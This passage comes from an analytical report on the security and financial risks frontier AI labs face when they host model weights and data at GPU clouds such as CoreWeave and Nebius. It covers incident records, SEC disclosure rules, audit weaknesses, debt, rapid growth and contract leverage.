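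Nebius's older incidents date from its years as part of Yandex. In 2021 Yandex disclosed that one of its system administrators had given outsiders access to nearly 5,000 customers' mailboxes for personal gain, and in 2023 about 45 gigabytes of Yandex source code appeared online. Nebius no longer owns the business that ran those systems, so neither incident is much evidence of how secure its cloud is today, though the first shows how much damage one administrator can do.

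### How these companies differ from cluster landlords

Fireworks runs openly available models for other companies and adapts them to those companies' data. Its more than 10,000 customers connect over the internet with access tokens. A GPU cloud such as CoreWeave earns most of its money by renting whole clusters to a few large customers. The cloud's staff and software can access the machines, but a lab that administers its own cluster doesn't need to store its datasets and passwords in the cloud's customer accounts. An inference provider has many more public access points, with more customers' secrets behind each one.

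Lightning AI is harder to classify because it became known for software that simplifies training but in early 2026 it announced a merger with Voltage Park, a neocloud with its own GPUs. The breach could therefore have happened in its software business or at a company that rents out GPU clusters.

The attackers' motives differ too. Google's security teams described a wave of "LLMjacking" in November 2026, in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and Fireworks considers its own breaches part of this wave. Nanos and colleagues argue that neoclouds and inference providers have become targets because Anthropic has made it harder for others to train models on its models' answers. This is plausible because people who lose legitimate access to a model may look for stolen access. These thieves want tokens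 they can sell quickly, whereas a state that wants a lab's weights would be more patient and try not to be noticed.

The number of breaches at inference providers is therefore not a good estimate of the risk to a lab that rents a dedicated cluster. But the route through Fireworks' host had nothing to do with selling inference, so any company with machines at that host might have been exposed in the same way.

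### The hyperscalers' longer record

Hyperscalers have had more publicly known incidents than neoclouds, partly because they have been in business longer and more people watch them. In 2019 a former Amazon employee exploited a badly configured firewall at Capital One, a bank that used AWS, and copied data on about 100 million people. In 2021 the security firm Wiz found a flaw in Azure that would have let it read thousands of customers' databases. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email, and a US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. In 2025 Oracle denied that anyone had breached its cloud, then told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers. This is a worse record than any neocloud's, but only the Azure flaw could have let one customer reach others' data, and criminals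 are not known to have used it before Wiz found it. The review board's report on Microsoft is also more detailed than anything outsiders have published about a break-in at a neocloud.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a group of providers has had no incidents at all. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how high the true rate could still be. If incidents happen independently at a constant yearly rate *r*, the probability of seeing none in *n* provider-years is e^(−rn). A provider-year is one provider operating for one year. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

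e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Five firms with four years each without a recorded incident have 20 provider-years, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the incident rate is 3/20, or 15% a year. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that. At 15% a year, the chance of at least one incident during a five-year contract, roughly the average length of CoreWeave's contracts, is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take 300 provider-years without a recorded incident, which the neocloud industry won't have for a long time.

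The true bound is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that every incident becomes public. If only half do, the bound doubles to 30% a year. In general, the bound is 3/(*pn*), where *p* is the share of incidents that become public, which nobody knows for neoclouds.

An experiment by the security company Dragos gives some idea of how much can go unnoticed. Between July and November 2026, it sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of "canary" credentials, which exist only to raise an alarm when someone uses them. Strangers visited the addresses and tried the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos concluded that attackers had compromised some providers and that others had mishandled their customers' data.

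The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had stolen prompts from three inference providers. The marketplace OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints from its list of those that promise not to store prompts. Before the researchers published their findings, the three providers could have pointed to clean records. The neocloud where the SemiAnalysis testers took over another tenant could have done the same if it counted only attacks by criminals.

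The calculation also assumes that the past resembles the present. A year without incidents at a small company is weak evidence about that company after it has grown several times larger, and the attackers change too.

A company that looks for intrusions and reports them will have a longer incident record than one that keeps few logs, so a lab learns more from how a provider detected an incident and how quickly it told its customers than from the number of incidents.

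### What US rules require

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, adopted its cybersecurity disclosure rules in July 2023. Under these rules, one of a listed US company's two main duties is to describe, in Item 1C of its annual report (Form 10-K), how it manages cybersecurity risks, who on the board and in management is responsible, and whether such risks, including past incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

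The company must also report a material incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The report must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but not technical details that would hinder the response. The US attorney general can allow a delay if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

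An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. This test protects shareholders, so a customer's losses matter only as far as they affect the company. Suppose an intruder copies everything stored at CoreWeave by a startup that pays it $5 million a year. Those payments equal about 0.1% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion, so CoreWeave could reasonably decide not to report the theft to investors. It would almost certainly have to report a theft of model weights from OpenAI or Meta, because losing either customer would badly hurt its business.

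Foreign companies listed in the US, such as Nebius, have looser disclosure duties. Their annual report, Form 20-F, contains a similar cybersecurity section, but they have no four-day deadline for reporting incidents. They must promptly file a Form 6-K about a material incident only if they disclose it elsewhere, for instance to meet a home-country or stock exchange requirement or to inform shareholders. European cybersecurity law separately requires cloud providers to warn a national authority within 24 hours of a significant incident, but the public doesn't see those warnings.

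Private companies have none of these duties to investors. Fireworks is private, and its customers learned about the breaches from the company itself. *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a detailed timeline from one customer, Notion, which makes a popular program for notes and documents. Fireworks first contacted Notion on November 2, nine days after the second breach, but the data it described turned out to be artificial test data. On November 6 Fireworks warned that customer data might be affected, and on November 8 it confirmed which data. They included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI, most of which had no label showing whose they were. Less than 1% of Notion's customer workspaces were affected.

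Notion responded by disconnecting from Fireworks within a day and deleting its data there a day later, but by then the attackers may have had the files for more than a week. A lab would need to replace stolen credentials within hours, so a public report to investors four business days after a decision would come too late to help it.

### CoreWeave's cybersecurity section

Board Cybersecurity's *CoreWeave, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026) reproduces Item 1C of the annual report that CoreWeave filed on March 2, 2026. Much of it could apply to almost any technology company. CoreWeave describes a "layered defense approach", a central list of risks, multi-factor authentication, incident response plans, and insurance. A lab should expect all of these, but the descriptions are too general to disprove.

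CoreWeave's most important specific statement is that it has not had a cybersecurity incident that materially affected its strategy, results or financial condition. It also says it doesn't believe any known risk is reasonably likely to do so. The SEC requires companies to address this question, so nearly all of them make a similar statement. CoreWeave's is still informative because investors can sue if it is false. A lab can use it to rule out a known disaster, but not smaller thefts from individual customers or intrusions that CoreWeave hasn't discovered.

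The SEC has acted against companies that used vague wording to hide incidents. In 2024 it fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew intruders had already taken gigabytes of its data. CoreWeave's risk factors, like those of most companies, warn that an incident "could harm our reputation". This wording is normal for a company that has had no incidents, but a reader can't tell from it whether CoreWeave has had any.

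CoreWeave says its full board, rather than a separate committee, oversees cybersecurity, and that the chief information security officer briefs the board once a year, with further updates as needed. This arrangement ensures that every director hears about the subject, but it may leave none of them with the time to study it closely. Amazon has a separate board committee for security.

Annual briefings are infrequent for a company growing as fast as CoreWeave. Its data centers' active power rose from about 360 megawatts to over 850 during 2025, so a director who relied only on those briefings would know mainly about a much smaller company. The extra updates may fill the gap, but CoreWeave doesn't report how many there were.

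According to the filing, CoreWeave also holds its cloud infrastructure suppliers to the same frameworks as its data-center landlords for the length of their contracts, and its contracts include duties to report incidents. An investor or a lab could ask whether a particular landlord has a current certificate. The mention of cloud suppliers suggests that CoreWeave runs some of its own systems on other companies' clouds, so a lab may want to know which of its data, such as account records or logs, ends up there.

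CoreWeave lists teams that monitor insider threats, test its defenses by attacking them, and track physical and geopolitical threats. These are the right specialties for a company that hosts frontier labs, and many companies don't mention them. However, each team could be a department or one person with several jobs.

Item 1C doesn't mention tenant separation, the cleaning of reused servers or the protection of model weights, and the SEC doesn't ask about them. The report's description of the business mentions secure isolation of workloads, but in general terms, next to phrases such as "top-tier industry best practices".

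### What Nebius, private neoclouds and Microsoft disclose

Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), the company's annual report for 2024, warns investors that its data centers face operational risks "related to cybersecurity, physical security and third-party dependencies". This warning could apply to any data-center company. Nebius' statements elsewhere about one responsible executive and more than 50 written policies are more useful, although Nebius made them voluntarily and the SEC did not prescribe their content. Nebius also has no four-day deadline for reporting incidents, so an investor learns less from the absence of an incident report by Nebius than from the absence of one by CoreWeave.

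Lambda and Crusoe grew with private funding, and private companies don't publish this kind of annual report. Before first selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus that describes the main risks to investors, including cyberattacks, but the SEC doesn't require it to include the Item 1C section on how the company manages cybersecurity risks. The first comparable document from either company would therefore be its first annual report after a listing.

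Among hyperscalers, Microsoft provides a useful example of incident reporting. On January 12, 2024, it discovered that a hacking group linked to Russia had guessed the password of an old test account and then read senior executives' email. It told investors on January 19, four business days later, although it had found no material effect on its operations. In March it added that the attackers had used what they stole to get into some of its source code. Customers learned much more from these filings, which described how the attack began and developed, than they could have from Microsoft's annual description of its security program.

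### Material weaknesses

Both CoreWeave and Nebius have reported material weaknesses in their internal control over financial reporting, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant misstatement in their accounts could go unnoticed. These aren't findings about the security of customers' data, but financial control and data security can overlap, because both involve limiting who can log in to a company's systems and change its records.

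The prospectus for CoreWeave's March 2025 stock-market listing disclosed that the company had weak general IT controls over the programs behind its financial reporting, didn't sufficiently separate financial duties between employees, and had too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations. General IT controls usually cover who can access a program, who can change it, and how quickly a departing employee loses access. Auditors test these controls for accounting systems, so the weakness doesn't show that CoreWeave handles access to its GPU servers badly, and different engineers may well run those servers with different tools. But a company that grew too fast to keep track of who could change its accounts may have had similar trouble elsewhere, so a lab has good reason to ask how CoreWeave controls access to its GPU servers.

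CoreWeave had not finished fixing the material weaknesses in its controls by spring 2026. Its annual report for 2025 still listed its ability to fix them as an uncertainty, and so did CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter. The company was rebuilding its controls while the revenue they had to cover more than doubled from a year earlier, to $2.08 billion in that quarter.

No outside auditor had yet reported on those controls. Large listed companies normally need such a report every year, but the SEC exempts newly listed ones in their first annual report. CoreWeave qualified for the exemption even though outside investors held shares worth about $39.6 billion in June 2025. Unless the rules change, the first auditor's opinion is due in early 2027, with its annual report for 2026.

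According to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2026), filed in February, the auditing firm Reanda gave an adverse opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting as of the end of 2024. Reanda did not object to the accounts themselves, which is possible because an auditor can check the figures directly even if the company's own safeguards would not reliably have caught a mistake. Nebius had sold most of its former business in 2024 and probably lost many of the people and systems that kept its accounts.

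Nebius's board proposed replacing Reanda with Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, for 2026. Nebius reported no disagreement with Reanda over accounting, which can be a reason for changing auditors, and Reanda confirmed this in a letter. It is also normal for a company growing this quickly to move to a larger firm.

The adverse opinion makes Nebius look worse than CoreWeave mainly because an auditor had to test its controls. The opinion doesn't show whether the faults included access to computer systems. A lab can check that, and whether Nebius has since fixed the faults, in the controls and procedures section of Nebius's annual reports (Item 15 of Form 20-F). The equivalent for CoreWeave is Item 9A of its 10-K. If either company reports weak access controls, a lab can ask whether the same login system also governs the company's employees' access to customers' servers.

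## Fast growth, debt and postponed security work

Security debt is security work that a company has postponed, leaving a known weakness in place. The work usually grows the longer it is put off. For example, a provider that leaves a DPU in its default mode saves a little effort when it installs the server. Once a tenant has used the machine, the provider has to reflash the card as well as change the setting, and it may need the current customer's consent to interrupt a job. If it has since used the same installation template in ten more buildings, it has to repair those too.

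Neoclouds are growing extremely fast, which gives them plenty of opportunity to postpone security work. They also owe a lot of money, which could make it harder to pay for that work later.

### Growth and debt in figures

CoreWeave's workforce grew faster than its number of data centers in 2025. According to its IPO prospectus, it had 881 employees and 32 data centers at the end of 2024. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives 2,189 employees and 43 data centers a year later, so the number of sites per 100 employees fell from 3.6 to 2.0. Power follows the number of GPUs more closely than the number of sites does, and staffing relative to power barely changed, from about 2.4 employees per megawatt in 2024 to 2.6 in 2025. Some of the new employees came from four software companies that CoreWeave bought that year, so the teams that run the clusters grew by less than the total.

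CoreWeave's active power then doubled again in the first nine months of 2026. To keep its 2025 ratio of employees to active power, the company would have needed about 4,400 employees by the end of September. It normally reports its headcount once a year, so outsiders may not learn until early 2027 whether hiring kept pace.

The sums of money involved have grown just as quickly. The figures below for CoreWeave's third quarter of 2026 come from Global Data Center Hub and EconoTimes. Those for Nebius in the same quarter come from two Chinese financial news services, 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026) and 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026).

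| | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,661 million | $981 million |
| Operating income | $207 million | $50 million |
| Interest expense | $846 million | $113 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 11% |
| Net loss | $709 million | $38 million |
| Planned capital spending, all of 2026 | $37–39 billion | About $27 billion |

CoreWeave's operating income covered only a quarter of its interest. Its debt reached $46.9 billion at the end of September, more than double the $21.4 billion on its balance sheet nine months earlier. Its operating lease liabilities, which are separate from this debt, rose from $8.2 billion in December to $16.3 billion in June (CoreWeave, 2026).

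CoreWeave's interest costs rose only slightly as a share of revenue, though, from 22% in the second quarter of 2025 to 25% a year later, so revenue has roughly kept up with borrowing. Before depreciation and some other costs, the company earned $1.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice its interest. Depreciation is still a real cost, because aging GPUs have to be replaced.

The larger strain comes from building. In the third quarter CoreWeave's operations brought in just under $2 billion in cash, but it spent $9.4 billion on equipment and had to raise the other $7.5 billion from lenders and investors. In November the company ruled out new unsecured borrowing for the time being, and one analyst called it a "structurally challenged business" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

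Nebius has less debt to service than CoreWeave but is building even faster for its size. Its planned 2026 spending is almost seven times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with about 2.6 times for CoreWeave. Nebius expects to spend $40–45 billion in 2027.

Lambda and Crusoe have been financed privately, so there are no equivalent quarterly accounts for them. Crusoe raised about $1.4 billion from investors in October 2025, and Lambda raised more than $1.5 billion a month later. Selling shares doesn't create interest payments, but both companies can also borrow, and a lab would have to ask them how much they owe.

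### Interest is expensive, and a security team is cheap

CoreWeave can afford several round-the-clock security teams despite the interest on its debt. A team of 20, enough to keep four kinds of specialist on duty at all times, would cost $8 million a year at $400,000 each. That is less than one day of CoreWeave's interest in the third quarter, and the company spent $9.4 billion on equipment in three months.

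For a small provider with $50 million in annual revenue, the same team would cost 16% of revenue. The provider would probably hire two or three people instead and patch once a month. Interest payments could limit it to two.

So for the largest neoclouds, financing pressure has to reach security in some other way, most plausibly by making time scarce.

### Delivery deadlines

A provider earns nothing from a cluster until the customer accepts it. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour brings in about $8 million a week. If the hardware cost $50,000 per GPU including networks, and the provider borrowed all of it at CoreWeave's average rate of 7.9%, it also pays $1.2 million a week in interest. When an engineer asks for one more week to check InfiniBand keys and DPU settings, the delay costs the company about as much as the 20-person team does in a year.

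The checks also come last in the schedule, so they get less time if buildings, power or chips arrive late, as they often do, and the handover date doesn't move. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) shows that delays are a current problem at Nebius. In September, CoreWeave had 2.9 gigawatts of power under contract but not yet running, and its landlords, builders and utilities control much of the timetable.

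CoreWeave warns in its annual report that customers may place "considerable pressure on us to meet tight development and capacity availability schedules". Customers have also started paying further ahead, and those who have paid in advance want their GPUs on time. According to Global Data Center Hub, the company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the three months after its November results, although more than $3 billion of that relates to machines already running.

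The best direct evidence is a provider in the SemiAnalysis audit that left out a management key while rushing to hand over a cluster. This is a single case, and the cluster was for testers, but deadlines encourage this kind of mistake.

Customers sometimes accept delays, however. In late 2025, a data-center developer fell behind schedule on a CoreWeave project. Fortune (2025) reported that the customer accepted later delivery and extended the contract's end date, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value, though it had to lower its revenue forecast for the year. A customer that will wait for a building would probably also wait a few days for a security check if someone asked. But an unfinished security setting, unlike a missing building, is not obvious to either side.

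### New sites run by other companies

CoreWeave leases its existing data centers and says it does not control how those facilities operate. It reviews their security measures but cannot guarantee they are sufficient. Some buildings need extensive refitting for liquid cooling and denser racks, which brings in contractors.

The company used to add such sites mostly in North America and Europe. Now more than 1.3 of its 4.6 contracted gigawatts are outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain. In each new country, the company deals with an unfamiliar landlord, newly hired technicians and a government with its own powers to demand access. A lab can prohibit storing its weights at a particular site, which removes most of that risk if the provider enforces the restriction in software as well as in the contract.

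Building its own sites would give CoreWeave more control. It has started with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey, but admits that it has limited experience. For a while, it could be worse at physical security than a landlord that has done the job for 20 years.

An attack through a landlord is plausible but mostly untested, and no public case shows an intruder reaching a neocloud's customers this way. The closest public case is the claimed theft of building diagrams from CyrusOne.

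### Buying companies along with their weaknesses

The acquisitions are better documented. CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, OpenPipe, Marimo and Monolith in 2025, and its annual report says it has acquired, and expects to keep acquiring, "companies with cybersecurity vulnerabilities or unsophisticated security measures". The statement is in a list of risks that lawyers write to prevent lawsuits, but it is unusually blunt even for such a list. The report doesn't say which company had which weakness.

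The easiest way into a company can be through a business it has acquired. Hackers broke into the Starwood hotel group's reservation system in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 and did not discover the intruders until 2018, after they had copied the records of several hundred million guests. Similarly, an intruder in a small software company could get into a GPU cloud's cluster if the cloud bought the company and connected its login system to the cluster.

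Research on hospitals gives an idea of the size of the effect. Nan Clement, an economist then at the University of Texas at Dallas, matched US hospital mergers between 2010 and 2022 with the data breaches hospitals must report to the government. About 6% of merging hospitals had a breach in the two-year window around the merger's closing date, compared with about 3% outside that window. Comparing merging hospitals with one another is sensible because hospitals that never merge may differ in many other ways.

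The doubling may not carry over to neoclouds. Merging hospitals have to combine old patient-record systems, while CoreWeave could leave Weights & Biases on separate systems for years. Part of the increase may also be old breaches that the buyer's engineers find when they look through the seller's network. The absolute increase is modest, at three percentage points.

The only possible example among neoclouds is Lightning AI, which was breached in the year it merged with Voltage Park, but the cause of the breach is unknown.

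### Loans secured on GPUs

CoreWeave finances most of its clusters with delayed-draw term loans. The lender commits a sum, and CoreWeave draws it in stages as it buys and installs equipment for a particular customer. The GPUs and the customer's contract are the collateral, and the customer's payments repay the loan.

This arrangement rewards finishing on time, which adds to the deadline pressure. It also gives lenders a reason to care about security, because repayment depends on a customer who could leave after a serious breach. That probably helps little in practice, since bankers can check that a provider has insurance and a SOC 2 report, but few would know to ask about partition keys.

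A newer type of loan could affect security more directly. CoreWeave has a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Kirkland (2026), the law firm that advised CoreWeave on the deal. Similar earlier loans relied on contracts that lasted as long as the debt. To repay this one, CoreWeave has to rent the same servers to somebody else for about the last two years of the loan.

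With shorter contracts, servers change tenants more often, and each change could leave the previous tenant's data or altered firmware behind. A server on a five-year contract might never change tenants before it retires, whereas one on three-year contracts changes at least once, and short rentals could add many more changes. CoreWeave's managers credited short-term contracts with part of its third-quarter margin improvement, so the company has a reason to sign more of them.

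High prices also give providers little reason to retire older servers. Management said that Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper GPUs rented for 30% to 50% more in the third quarter than in the second. Servers with these GPUs lack the newest protections, such as a DPU that controls the backend network.

### Where the engineers go

Even a well-funded provider can't quickly hire people who understand InfiniBand or server firmware. As it grows, it has to divide the specialists it has between opening new clusters, which customers are waiting for, and repairing old ones.

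CoreWeave's annual report states that growth "places a significant strain" on the company's engineering and other resources, and that work for its largest customers can delay other important projects. The report doesn't mention security work among these projects, but a security fix that no customer has asked for is an obvious candidate for delay.

The company also keeps adding products that need protecting. In the second quarter of 2026, it launched private fiber links to other clouds (beginning with Google Cloud), a version of its Slurm software that runs across several clouds, and a storage cache that extends into other clouds. Each creates a new connection that engineers have to secure. Another launch, CoreWeave Sandboxes, is partly a security product because it gives AI agents isolated environments in which to run commands, so new development doesn't always compete with security work.

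Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether neoclouds are postponing security work. CoreWeave's general and administrative costs were almost flat, at $178 million in the second quarter of 2026 against $174 million a year earlier, while revenue more than doubled. This is weak evidence of underspending on security, because the earlier quarter probably included one-off acquisition costs and the company doesn't say where it books its security staff. The age of unpatched flaws would be better evidence, but no neocloud publishes it.

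### Rich companies postpone security too

Debt is probably not the main cause of postponed security work. Microsoft pays for data centers out of its own cash, yet the US review board that examined the 2023 theft of officials' email concluded that Microsoft's culture had given security investment too low a priority. Hyperscalers are also racing to install GPUs, and some rent from neoclouds because they can't build quickly enough.

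In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues compared US listed companies that suffered successful cyberattacks with those that did not. Attacks were more likely at firms that were more visible, more highly valued and richer in intangible assets such as brands and software. The study doesn't isolate the effect of debt, and well-known firms may have more of their breaches reported, but the results suggest that attackers choose targets by what there is to steal. CoreWeave similarly says that its size, stock-market listing and customers' data may make it a valuable target. If attackers do choose targets this way, fast growth raises the danger even if a company's defenses stay as good as they were.

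Young companies also have an advantage. CoreWeave, which launched its cloud in 2020, could put a DPU in its servers and give each customer whole machines without first moving millions of users off an older design. But this advantage fades quickly. The provider in the audit's takeover case, for example, had stopped patching.

Large customers can also pay for security that a provider would not otherwise buy. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so a breach that drove it away could have ruined the company. Few hyperscalers would be hurt as much by losing one customer. The incentive is weaker at a provider with hundreds of small customers, because losing any one of them would do little harm. Prepayments also help a provider that would otherwise be short of cash, by reducing its need to borrow at 7.9%.

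The evidence that speed weakens security is better than the evidence that debt does. Deadlines have been linked to weak security in at least one documented case, and mergers have had a measured effect in another industry. Debt matters mainly because it makes every week of delay more expensive and raises the chance that a provider will fail.

### What happens if a provider fails

CoreWeave's growth depends on regularly raising new money. At the end of June it had $5.5 billion in unrestricted cash and $7.5 billion of debt due within a year. If lenders stopped lending, it could cut its equipment orders sharply and rely on revenue from existing contracts, which are mostly "take or pay", so customers must pay whether or not they use the machines. Smaller providers have less to fall back on. Global Data Center Hub argues that the ability to raise money is becoming the main advantage in this business.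 It attributes part of the industry's current profit to scarcity pricing, which it expects to end when supply catches up. Providers that are viable only at today's prices would then be at risk of failing.

A breach of loan terms doesn't by itself interrupt service. CoreWeave disclosed in its prospectus that it broke several terms of a $7.6 billion loan in 2024, and the lenders waived the breaches. Lenders usually prefer a waiver because a running cluster with a paying customer is worth far more than used servers in a warehouse.

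If a neocloud defaults and its lenders decide to act, US law generally lets them take the equipment that secures the loan, without a court order if they can do so peacefully. In a locked data center they would need cooperation from the provider or the landlord, so they would more likely take over the subsidiary that owns the GPUs and hire another company to run it. The lab's contract might stay almost unchanged, but staff the lab had never vetted would have administrator rights over the management controllers, DPUs and storage.

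A company that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy is protected from such seizures and keeps operating under court supervision while it negotiates with its creditors. It can ask the court for permission to abandon contracts that lose money, which would leave a lab without its cluster and with only a claim for damages. It can also sell the business, and lenders can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash. Customers who paid in advance would normally be repaid after the lenders whose loans are secured by the GPUs. CoreWeave held $9.7 billion of advance payments in June.

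Bankruptcy can be uneventful for customers. Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that now provides data centers to CoreWeave, spent about 13 months in Chapter 11 and kept its machines running throughout. But in September 2013, the cloud storage company Nirvanix gave its customers about two weeks to move their data out. It later extended the deadline by two weeks, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 1.

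Two weeks is enough time for a lab to move its model weights, which it could copy in minutes, but might not be enough to move everything else. Ten petabytes of training data would take about nine days over an otherwise idle 100-gigabit connection, or a little over two days on the 400-gigabit links that CoreWeave offers. Other customers would be leaving at the same time, which could slow the transfer. A lab that keeps a current copy elsewhere avoids this problem.

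Security is likely to decline before the service does. Engineers who can find other jobs leave early, taking their knowledge of how the network is partitioned. Those who remain have to keep the cluster running, so they may put off installing patches and removing former colleagues' accounts. A provider that already struggled to control access to its accounting systems, as CoreWeave did, would find this harder with half the staff. A state would also be likely to try to recruit discontented employees with working passwords.

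When a neocloud goes bankrupt, someone has to dispose of its hardware. In 2016 Morgan Stanley, a solvent bank with a large security staff, hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to clear out two data centers. The movers sold the equipment, and some drives ended up on an internet auction site with customers' personal data still on them. The SEC fined the bank $35 million in 2022. A bankrupt neocloud would have fewer people to supervise the movers, and its creditors would want the servers sold quickly. A buyer might then find a lab's checkpoints on the drives unless the lab had encrypted them.

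## How much frontier labs depend on neoclouds and what they can demand

A lab can guard against many of these dangers in its contract, for example by requiring the provider to destroy broken drives, reserve spare servers, or ask the lab's permission before another company takes over a site. Whether the provider agrees depends on how badly it needs the lab as a customer, and that need is usually greatest before the lab signs.

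### Who rents from whom

The table lists the main deals that were public in early December 2026. Anthropic disclosed many of its commitments in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in November. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cover them in detail. Most of the other figures come from the companies' announcements.

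| Customer | Provider | Value and term | Use or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | $22.4 billion, in three deals during 2025 | Training |
| OpenAI | Crusoe, through Oracle | Part of a larger contract with Oracle | Training and serving |
| Meta | CoreWeave | Up to $14.2 billion through 2031, and about $21 billion through 2032 | Mainly serving in the newer deal |
| Meta | Nebius | About $3 billion and up to $27 billion, each over five years | Not stated |
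| Microsoft | Nebius | $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion through 2031 | Not stated |
| Google | CoreWeave | Undisclosed | Resale through Google Cloud |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Probably serving, at least at first |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack | $50 billion, announced in 2025 | New sites in Texas and New York |
| Anthropic | Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion over six years | Site due at the end of 2027 |
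| Anthropic | Lambda | $34.9 billion | Site under construction |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | Undisclosed, several years | Development and serving |

SpaceX was mainly a rocket and satellite company until 2026, when it merged with xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, and began renting out GPUs. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two data centers where Anthropic rents capacity. Anthropic's work therefore runs on machines that a competing lab operates.

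Neoclouds account for a modest share of what the largest labs have promised to buy. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, together about 31%. Lambda and Nscale together account for about 9%, and neither has finished the site it would use for Anthropic. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, more than ten times the value of its CoreWeave deals. Meta and Google own most of the data centers they use.

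These totals understate how much a lab may depend on one outside host today. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense. SpaceX earned almost exactly $5 billion that quarter from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Neither company has confirmed that the two sums are the same money. If they are, about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter went to SpaceX.

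### The resale chain

A lab can't always tell from its contract whose machines it is using. SiliconANGLE (2025) names Microsoft and Google as CoreWeave customers, and Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google would use CoreWeave's capacity to serve OpenAI. In that arrangement, OpenAI pays Google, which pays CoreWeave, which pays the owner of the building.

Anthropic's deal with Lambda involves even more companies. According to Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda*, Hut 8, a former Bitcoin miner, is building the data center in Texas. Nvidia holds the lease on it, supplies the chips and owns part of Lambda, which will run the service. Hut 8's staff may control the doors and the power while Lambda's staff administer the servers, so Anthropic has to check both companies.

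A lab that rents neocloud capacity through a hyperscaler may also not get the protections it thinks it is paying for. Microsoft puts its Cerberus security chips in its own servers, but a server that belongs to Nebius may not have one. The lab has no contract with the neocloud, so it can't inspect the site or demand a repair directly. It also hears about break-ins later. Notion first heard from Fireworks nine days after attackers came in through Fireworks' host.

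The one advantage of resale is that Microsoft is a far more demanding customer than most labs and has the engineers to check what it rents. A lab can get some of that benefit, and avoid most surprises, if its contract with the hyperscaler names the permitted sites and operators, requires the lab's consent to any change, and holds every subcontractor to the same security terms.

### Bargaining power before the lab signs

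A lab has the most power over a provider that would be small without it. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's revenue. The contract is worth about 23 times revenue for Nscale and 39% of revenue for Akamai, an older internet company that has moved into AI hosting, but only about 4% for Google's parent company, 2% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. Nscale could hardly refuse a reasonable security request from Anthropic. Google could, but it already has most of the controls a lab would ask for.

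The lab's contract is also worth more to a neocloud than the rent, because lenders accept it as security for loans. The analyst Nick Patience noted that Nvidia made such contracts more valuable in November, when it said it would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds. Nvidia's commitments now apply only once a neocloud has its own financing and running capacity. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers. He isn't neutral, because his company SpaceX competes with them for customers, but Nscale still hasn't found the financing for its Anthropic site.

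Customers have used this power for financial gain. When CoreWeave signed its first contract with OpenAI in March 2025, it gave OpenAI $350 million of its own shares, which its accounts record as a contract incentive for a "strategic customer". A provider willing to give that much stock would presumably also have agreed to lock its DPUs.

CoreWeave has become less dependent on any one customer since then. Its largest customer's share of the backlog, the signed work it has yet to bill, fell from about 85% at the start of 2025 to about 35% that autumn, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. By the end of September 2026 the backlog had reached $132.5 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in August that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", as Fortune reported. A provider with that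 much demand can turn down a customer whose requirements would delay a cluster, because other customers will take the machines.

Prepayment shifts power too, because a customer who has paid in advance can no longer withhold the rent until the provider fixes a problem.

### What it costs to leave

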